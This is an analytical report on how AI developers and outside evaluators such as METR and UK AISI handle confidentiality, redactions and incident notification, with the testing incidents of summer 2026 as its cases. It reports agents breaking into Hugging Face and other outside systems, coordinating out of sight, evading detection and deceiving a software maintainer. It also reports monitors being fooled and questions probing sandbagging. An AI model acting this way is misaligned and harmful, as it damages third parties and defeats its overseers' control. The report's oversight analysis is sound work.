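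Although OpenAI's review kept some of the GPT-5 checklist's wording out of the published report, METR gave Anthropic a similar list a few weeks later and printed it in full in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR asked Anthropic whether it could confirm, among other things, that:

- it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities METR was assessing
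- it had not penalized the model for writing about deception or scheming in its reasoning
- it had never observed the model trying to do badly in evaluations, and had run monitoring that should have detected this
- METR's access was sufficient to get performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally
- it had shared everything researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous capabilities

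The last item is the closest to a notification duty for the developer. A company that confirmed it while withholding an alarming internal result would have made a false statement, whereas without the item the company could say that nobody had asked. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers or say which items the company had confirmed, and METR mentioned no penalty for a wrong answer.

METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's employees read the answers, and sought interviews with employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but this was a weak check because it had completed only one interview by the time it finished the review.

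METR's written follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem. An attestation can be wrong even when the developer is trying to be accurate, because whoever answers may not know everything the training teams did. Evaluators therefore have good reason to ask for the evidence behind the most important answers.

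### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The checklist for Anthropic was part of METR's review of a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic was withholding.

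METR judged these cuts by four criteria:

- their general nature and extent
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether the hidden text mattered to any disagreement between METR and Anthropic

METR found the cuts small and justified on balance. They covered topics such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR also confirmed that the public version marked every cut, so readers could trust that the rest was intact. It asked Anthropic to summarize the withheld evidence about differences in capability between models, because METR's conclusions depended on that evidence. The final report then disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4, without giving the figure.

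METR also needed Anthropic's permission to ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4. Anthropic agreed, but the requirement meant that two evaluators who had studied the same model could not discuss their findings without the developer's consent. That would be a serious obstacle if both had seen something alarming and neither knew about the other's finding.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR commented on five withheld passages, four of which Anthropic had labeled as intellectual property and one as a public safety matter. METR found the four intellectual property labels appropriate, although it noted that one of those passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. It thought the public safety label should also mention operational security. It agreed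 that publishing any of the five passages in full would have some downside for Anthropic and would not improve the public's understanding much, but thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little downside.

METR commented only on passages that Anthropic had written into the report and then removed. Anthropic had also told METR many things in private messages, but METR did not assess whether those belonged in the public report. A developer could therefore avoid an evaluator's comment on a sensitive fact by never including it in the draft.

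METR's own review did reveal some of what it had learned privately. For example, Anthropic had told METR about methodological problems in its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse at this than Anthropic reported. METR published this information and said that it was slightly less worried about such hidden tasks as a result, but thought errors elsewhere in the report were slightly more likely.

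Anthropic's review of METR's text led to one change, in which METR reworded a minor criticism to reveal less about the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's entire review. METR said Anthropic had this right because the arrangement was a pilot, and that it wanted future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information.

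Two other terms reduced the risk posed by the veto. METR could say whether Anthropic had required any redactions, and it could say publicly at any time that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, anyone METR had told about it would eventually have noticed that it never appeared, but they wouldn't have learned what METR had found.

Anthropic kept the same veto over a third review, which was much more critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this. The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 percent.

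Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Five participants had initially given a higher answer, and Anthropic had followed up with them. Anthropic privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR published this, called Anthropic's sentence inaccurate, and said it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The agreement would have let Anthropic stop METR from doing so, but Anthropic made no redactions. This is probably the best example from the period of an evaluator using private access to correct a developer's public claim about safety.

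### The Frontier Risk Report

Each engagement described so far concerned a single company's model or argument. In late 2025, METR announced in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that it wanted to assess whole companies at regular intervals and combine the results into public reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements, but neither METR nor the firm has published the text.

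METR organized the pilot, which concerned the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

1. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied nonpublic information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving.
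2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its nonpublic information METR could disclose. It could have facts removed, or have METR present them without naming the company.
4. Until a company had approved any such information, it could leave the pilot without public notice.
5. METR wrote the industry report and sent all four companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. METR told them that this was a courtesy and not a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.
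6. METR published the report, which runs to more than 300 pages, in May.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at the time, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The agreements gave no company the right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements. A company could keep its own secrets out of the report, but it couldn't veto METR's conclusions or stop METR from publishing what the other three companies had approved.

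The process also made some incidents public. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), its public chart of agents' misbehavior combined cases from companies' own publications, cheating in METR's tests, and incidents that companies had reported to METR privately. The report also discussed some findings from a METR researcher who had spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the system that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort.

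In a single statement at the front of the report, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. This helps readers who mainly want to know whether they can trust those conclusions, but it relies heavily on METR's judgment. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that a number of interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. Readers with other questions may be missing information they need. For example, a bank choosing between two companies' agents might care a great deal about which company had a particular incident, but METR let companies stay anonymous and tried not to invite comparisons between them.

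The exit option makes the report even harder to interpret, because all four named companies stayed but readers can't tell whether a fifth began the process and left. If the company with the most worrying evidence is also the most likely to leave, an industry report will make the industry look safer than it is. Anthropic's earlier agreement was better on this point because it allowed METR to disclose the review while it was taking place.

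METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies. This influenced the design of the pilot, including the exit option, and smaller decisions along the way. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions and said that future assessments should follow clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

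Leaving out a claim that is both weakly supported and irrelevant is ordinary good editing. METR's high bar for contesting redactions is more troubling, because a company that expects the evaluator to contest only the worst redactions has no reason to propose fewer. A reader who commented on METR's Substack post concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

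METR's record supports that view, at least for unreleased models. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which METR could study without the developers' help. Companies also benefit from partnerships, because outside testing makes their safety claims more believable. But a company that fell out with METR could hire another evaluator, while METR could not get that company's internal models elsewhere.

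### Confidentiality inside METR

METR also limits what its own staff can tell one another. Its six confidentiality levels run from public information to information it "silos", or restricts to the people on one project. The levels cover METR's relationships with developers, its policy work, its funding and its access to unreleased models. According to METR, every document and Slack channel has a label showing its level, and technical controls stop staff from sharing a document outside the organization unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. When staff comment on a developer, they must rely only on public information.

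These rules are sensible protection against leaks, and without them developers would probably share less. But they could also delay a warning. Suppose a METR researcher testing an unreleased model sees it hide stolen passwords where a later copy of itself could find them. She can discuss this only with the few colleagues on the same evaluation. If the colleague who knows most about password theft works on something else, she can't show him the transcript. If he has seen the same behavior in another company's model, METR will have evidence that the problem extends beyond one developer, but neither of them will know it.

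METR can widen access to a silo when it needs to. During the first Anthropic review, it began with a small team and was later able to share the information with the rest of its core staff. For an emergency, it would help if METR decided in advance who may see information from all the silos and got each developer's agreement. METR's published account of its policy includes a rule for urgent security problems, under which automated systems escalate any alert that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. The account doesn't describe a similar rule for alarming behavior by a model, but it is only a high-level summary, so METR may well have one.

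### Publication and urgent notice

The published terms deal mostly with publication, which was slow. The table uses the dates that METR and its reports give.

| METR's work | Start | Publication | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | August 20, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 69 |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | February 11, 2026 | March 12, 2026 | 29 |
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research | March 6, 2026 | May 8, 2026 | 63 |
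| Frontier Risk Report | February 16, 2026 | May 19, 2026 | 92 |

Most of this time went into analysis and discussion, and little into Anthropic's approval. METR submitted its Opus 4.6 review for approval on March 4 and published it eight days later. These delays are acceptable for a considered judgment of a company's safety argument, but would be far too long for a warning that a model was attacking someone's servers.

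None of the published terms sets a deadline for urgent notice. The lack of a deadline probably mattered least between the evaluator and the developer, who were already in close contact. For example, METR and Anthropic shared a Slack channel during the reviews, so METR could have reported an urgent problem within minutes. But a message there doesn't oblige anyone at the company to act on it, or even to pass it to someone who can.

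Industry guidance did not fill the gap. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) described how its members use outside assessors. It said that developers should give assessors only the minimum information they need, and that assessors should sign confidentiality agreements and show that they can keep secrets before they get access. It also said that protocols for sharing findings still needed work. The Forum presented all this as emerging practice, so its members had not promised to follow it.

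OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) is about making results reliable. It recommends that evaluators report the exact system they tested, the budget they gave it and how they checked for problems such as cheating, where security and confidentiality allow. It leaves open how to evaluate misalignment, and has no advice on whom to tell about a dangerous result or how quickly.

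OpenAI set a useful example of how to respond to findings when outside assessors reviewed its risk tests for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. That doesn't oblige OpenAI to do the same next time, but an evaluation contract could easily require it.

The largest gap was in what evaluators could tell anyone other than the developer. Suppose that in March 2026, during the pilot, METR had learned from one company's private records that the company's agents were disguising their actions, and had good reason to think that a second company's agents would do the same. METR could have discussed the incident with the first company immediately, but would have needed that company's consent to give the second company the details. If the first company had agreed to anonymous publication, the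 second might have read about the incident in May.

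## The testing incidents of July and August 2026: who was told, and when

In the summer of 2026, models under test attacked real companies and people. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attacked outside systems from a test environment belonging to Irregular, which runs cybersecurity evaluations for developers. Agents that UK AISI was testing tried to trick the maintainers of an open-source software project. Laws and published contract terms barely covered urgent notice in such cases, so the organizations largely had to decide for themselves whom to tell and how soon.

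### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards and intended the agents to have no direct access to the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 shows that its staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
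- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue.
- On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the service that supplied them with software packages, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline.
- On July 6, OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, the company that makes the software.
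- On July 7, cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

OpenAI told JFrog within about a day of discovering the break-in. It followed the software industry's long-established customs for reporting a flaw to its vendor, but it had no equally clear routine for strange behavior by agents. Some of its staff had seen the message board in May and June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it in early July. A duty to notify outsiders would have achieved little at that point, because the people who would have had to carry it out lacked the information.

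The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 9 to July 13, when the company cut off the agents' access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. On July 16, it announced the break-in, advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents, but the company didn't know which model they ran on.

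The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to another ExploitGym run, which they did not yet connect with Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and found an OpenAI hostname in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection that day and the public on July 21.

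By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack, so the notice came too late to prevent harm. It was still useful because the agents had downloaded private data and shared stolen credentials with one another on OpenAI's systems, where only OpenAI could look for the copies.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, OpenAI could have stopped the run or warned Hugging Face in time. But OpenAI made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for.

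On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to say that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the attack, and a few more accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the owners of those services. The accounts belonged to the services' users, who depended on each service to pass on the warning unless OpenAI also contacted them directly.

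Hugging Face learned that OpenAI was responsible a day before the public did, but the public waited much longer to learn what OpenAI had known beforehand. Fortune (2026) noted on July 29 that key dates were still missing from the timeline. On August 26, OpenAI gave its fullest account of the earlier alerts, 36 days after its first announcement.

### METR's investigation

According to The Decoder, METR had just called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. On July 29, METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate the attack together with Redwood Research, and OpenAI announced the investigation the same day.

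Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked to include the last question and set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13.

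That scope excluded most of the notification history. METR did not assess how OpenAI investigated the incident or what OpenAI planned to change. It also did not examine the message boards that agents used in May or the attack on OpenAI's systems after July 13, and it did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of when its staff received each alert and how they interpreted it.

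METR established why notice was due. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks, but this very rarely stopped them. METR also found that the agents did not try to alert a human and hardly ever considered it. A developer evidently can't rely on agents to report one another, even when hundreds of them could.

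The investigation also shows how an evaluator can get better evidence by stating publicly what it lacks. OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. On August 3, METR proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead with what it had if it could describe the gaps in its report. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting everything would take substantial time. METR then found 15 messages about the attack in a random sample from the board, but could trace only three of them to agents in its transcripts. In its August 7 draft, METR warned that it might be missing important events. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger sample, found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity, and invited the team back to study a fuller set. METR estimated that the resulting set of about 1,300 transcripts covered a bit over 90 percent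 of the agents' activity on the board.

METR couldn't query the main model, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had locked away after the attack. Because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no specific case of deception in the model's analysis but couldn't rule it out.

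OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some context about how the prototype was trained and used. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR received roughly $400,000 in free model use but no other payment. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgment while drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

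The report came out 28 days after the agreement. That is quick for an investigation of this size, but Hugging Face and other outsiders at risk could not have waited that long.

### Irregular's test environment

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look for similar behavior by its own models. It began reviewing records of its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 and stopped all such evaluations that day after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April.

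In all three incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations. In the most serious case, it took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organization's live data.

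Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Anthropic had found the problem in its own review of the transcripts, and neither it nor Irregular had known that the machines were online. Evaluators normally report findings to the developer, but here the developer informed the evaluator. A contract that required only the evaluator to report incidents would not have required Anthropic to notify Irregular.

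The affected organizations were even less likely to find out on their own. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They might never have known about it without Anthropic's review. By July 30, Anthropic had not yet reached the third. A contract could allow for such cases by requiring a prompt attempt at contact, much as CERT/CC counts its 45-day disclosure period from its first attempt to reach a vendor.

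Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and sent the notices the following Monday. Although the intrusion had gone unnoticed since the spring, the three-day delay still mattered. Claude had copied one organization's credentials to a collection point outside that organization's control, and the organization couldn't replace them until it knew about the intrusion. A 24-hour deadline would have required Anthropic to send the notices by Saturday.

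One of the incidents also affected people whom Claude had not targeted. Claude published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, which was among the three organizations. Anthropic also notified PyPI's team, but its account doesn't mention any notice to the owners of the other 14 systems, who may have been hard to identify.

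On July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet from Irregular's test environment. OpenAI (2026) explains that a fictional target in one test had the same name as a real website, which the model broke into. Anthropic described the same kind of coincidence in one of its own incidents. Irregular had paused the evaluations, and OpenAI reported on August 4 that the affected third parties had been notified. OpenAI didn't say when they were notified or when the attack happened.

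Meta's case became public last. A letter to the company from Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester dates Meta's disclosure to August 5 (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). Fortune (2026) instead reports that the news site The Information broke the story on August 6 and Meta then confirmed it. Meta's model had exploited a flaw in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly left the model with internet access. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Neither company's public statements established when Irregular told Meta, or when either company notified the attacked organization.

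Irregular contacted OpenAI a day before Anthropic's post appeared, and also told it about related incidents at other developers. The timing suggests that Anthropic's message led Irregular to check its work for other clients, although Irregular hadn't explained this publicly when Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) quoted it as saying its investigation was continuing. If so, the warning passed between competitors faster through Irregular than through public disclosures.

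An evaluator with several clients is well placed to warn them about a faulty test environment, because it can recognize that the fault affects all of them. But each client's confidentiality terms limit the details it can share. A general exception for faults in the evaluator's own equipment would be easy to justify, since a warning about them needn't reveal anything about a client's model.

### UK AISI's cyber evaluation

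UK AISI's incident began on July 25, while the companies were still investigating their own. The institute was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

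In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it said several cases came close to causing it.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28. Within about an hour, it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It reviewed all 122 runs over the following hours and days. UK AISI told OpenAI on August 3, six days after the detection, and both organizations had published accounts by August 4.

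The public record is less complete for everyone else. UK AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing, and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties. Its report gives no dates for these notices or for telling Anthropic, whose model had taken nearly all the actions. The maintainer had protected the project without knowing that the strangers were an AI model in a government test. Only UK AISI could have told the maintainer this, and the maintainer could have used the information to look for other attempts.

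The institute had good reason to review the runs before making detailed claims about either developer's model. But it knew on the first day that an agent had attacked a real project, and it could have sent a two-sentence notice then. It hasn't publicly explained why it took six days to notify OpenAI.

Nobody seems to have considered that Anthropic could also have warned UK AISI. By July 24, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a cybersecurity test. UK AISI's agents, most of them running on the same model, began their unsanctioned actions the next day. Neither organization's account mentions a warning from Anthropic to the institute in between.

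Such a warning might not have changed anything. Anthropic's tests had gone wrong because the model was online by mistake, whereas UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. OpenAI's announcement had also been public for four days, and UK AISI concedes that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough. Still, anyone else testing a model with its safeguards off needs to know that the model has just attacked outsiders. The developer can easily notify them because it has a list of everyone it has given such access.

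### How long each notice took

The table gives the dates in the published accounts. The figures in parentheses are the days since the first action against an outsider.

| Incident | First outside action | Detection | Developer knew | Notice to those affected | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | July 9 | By July 13, by Hugging Face (4) | July 20 (11) | July 20 (11) | July 16, by Hugging Face (7); July 21, by OpenAI (12) |
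| Anthropic's models in Irregular's environment | April, for the earliest | July 24 (85 to 114) | July 24 (85 to 114) | July 27, with one organization still not reached on July 30 (88 to 117) | July 30 (91 to 120) |
| OpenAI's models in Irregular's environment | Not published | Not published | July 29 | By August 4 | August 4 |
| Meta's model in Irregular's environment | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | August 5 or 6 |
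| UK AISI's evaluation | July 25 | July 28 (3) | OpenAI on August 3 (9); Anthropic's date not published | GitHub before publication; exact date not published | August 4 (10) |

Most of the longest delay passed before Anthropic detected the incident. Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to find its earliest incident, depending on when in April it occurred, and three more days to notify the organizations. They would have learned of it at most three days sooner if Anthropic had been required to notify them immediately, but could have learned of it months sooner if Anthropic had been required to review test transcripts promptly.

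UK AISI's delay came at a different stage. It detected the activity within three days of the first action, then took twice as long to tell OpenAI. A deadline in an evaluation agreement could shorten this kind of delay. OpenAI was the quickest once it had made the connection, informing Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI was under more pressure than the others to explain itself quickly.

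These comparisons are rough because there are only a handful of cases and the organizations involved supplied nearly all the dates. "Detection" can also mean the first alert, the first suspicion or a confirmed finding. OpenAI's delay looks much longer when counted from the June 27 alert than from July 20.

The cases also can't show how common such incidents are. Anthropic found its three only because it searched, and a developer that didn't search would have none to report. At least one other evaluation went wrong that summer, while a company called Frontier Security was testing the model Kimi with UK AISI's benchmark software, according to ComplexDiscovery, a site that covers cybersecurity and legal technology. The site warns against treating all these events as one failure, since different controls failed in each. The same caution applies to the notices, because a change that would have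 helped Hugging Face might not have helped the organizations that Claude attacked.

### The legal deadlines

California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. None of the summer's other incidents triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

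This follows from the law's narrow definitions. No one is known to have been hurt, and the losses were far below $1 billion. UK AISI's agent deceived a software maintainer, but the clause on deception covers only a model that deceives its own developer. The New York and Illinois deadlines did not yet apply.

The EU's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches comes closer to applying, though whether it does is debatable. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the break-in did not clearly cause any of the harms listed in the AI Act.

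If the incidents had counted and the deadlines had run from July 20, OpenAI would have had to report by July 23 under a 72-hour rule or by August 4 under a 15-day rule. Its public announcement on July 21 came before both dates, but a blog post is not a report to a regulator. If the 72 hours had started on July 5, when responders found that an intruder controlled one of OpenAI's own services, they would have ended on July 8, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. A report by then might have made someone ask whether it was safe to resume the evaluations.

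For Anthropic, the 72 hours from July 24 ended on July 27, the day it notified Irregular, the three organizations and PyPI's team. In its account, Anthropic doesn't mention a report to any government.

A 72-hour deadline starting when UK AISI detected its incident on July 28 would have expired on July 31, three days before OpenAI heard about the incident. A deadline starting when OpenAI heard would have expired on August 6.

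On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. The bill's reporting duty would apply only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so it would probably not have required OpenAI to report the attack. The draft was dated July 13, before anyone had disclosed the attack.

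An exception for tests makes sense when the harmful behavior stays inside the test. It makes much less sense once the model has broken into another company, because the victim's losses are the same whether or not the developer was running a benchmark. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena argued in Lawfare that the incident showed the need for better information-sharing requirements, and they have a strong case. OpenAI later asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to The Next Web.

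### What the parties promised to change

OpenAI made the most direct promise about notification. On August 4, it said that in the coming weeks it would review how it works with outside testers, including how they agree on internet access, reduced safeguards and conditions for stopping a test. The review would also establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". OpenAI planned to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to discuss shared practices.

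The plan in OpenAI's August 26 report is mainly about its own staff. Automated monitors would read the agents' reasoning and actions, with the goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts would page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This would have changed the response on June 27, when the on-call staff let the run continue.

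OpenAI said the monitoring was already deployed but still expanding toward full coverage. It was still preparing the rest of its new protocol, which will specify which behaviors staff must escalate and who can decide to stop a run or coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate". Deciding in advance who has that authority should help, but the plan sets no deadline for telling a victim. It also has no section on outside evaluators, so the process OpenAI promised them on August 4 would have to come separately.

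UK AISI promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and checks that tasks are solvable as intended. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behavior. It has done at least some of this work. Its October 1 update described the security changes it had made and the work that remained, and on October 23 it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project. Its original list of lessons covered preventing and detecting incidents but set no deadline for telling developers or affected people about future incidents.

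OpenAI said that Irregular had added safeguards to its test environment and was preparing a white paper on containing models and running cybersecurity evaluations securely. OpenAI's description of the paper doesn't mention notification. There is no clear public evidence that the paper, or OpenAI's new process for outside testers, was complete by early December.

Anthropic promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its vendors. It later announced some changes to its security and alignment work, and still planned an independent review by METR. UK AISI had also said it intended to have METR review its incident. If those reviews cover when each organization learned of the attacks and whom it told, they could provide the independent check on notification that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded.

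## September to November 2026: the terms for evaluators working inside developers

In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them for alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. Anthropic adopted this step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies.

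Amodei's larger aim was to slow AI development. He thought that AI had begun to speed up AI research dangerously, and that a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. Companies that promised to slow down would need someone to verify that they had, and embedded evaluators could do this. Reporting incidents was only part of their role, and in his summary of the plan Amodei does not specify who would receive the reports or by when.

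There was already reason to doubt that companies would disclose every incident themselves. Researchers had found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to exchange tips on evading detection. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that OpenAI had not disclosed this. Nolan also reported that Anthropic's evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and publish without its editorial control.

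Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge on September 12, the day Amodei's essay appeared. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signers left open the possibility of making the accord law (Webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

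Anthropic describes the relevant promise as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is much weaker than the September pledges, because a company could keep it without letting anyone work in its offices or read its internal records.

The difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its new program for outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds this claim plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. He takes the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from it.

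### METR's October principles

METR published its own principles on October 14, under the title "Our approach to working with AI companies". They apply to projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. METR also proposed three kinds of assessment that it wants to carry out with developers:

- an alignment assessment, which would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment
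- a control assessment, which would ask whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- an assessment of how much AI automation is speeding up the developer's progress

The alignment assessment would improve notification the most, because an evaluator who reads a developer's incident records can see which incidents the company never reported. An evaluator who only tests a finished model has to rely on the company to disclose them.

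Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from work METR published in November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states the same terms and attributes the disclosure rights to METR's published approach.

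If METR concluded that a company's monitors would probably stop a rogue agent, readers could learn whether the company had removed nothing, only details that barely affect the conclusion, or evidence on which the conclusion depends. In the last case, readers would know that they were relying on METR's judgment, which they still couldn't check. But they would be better off than under the agreements of early 2026, when Anthropic could have vetoed an entire review.

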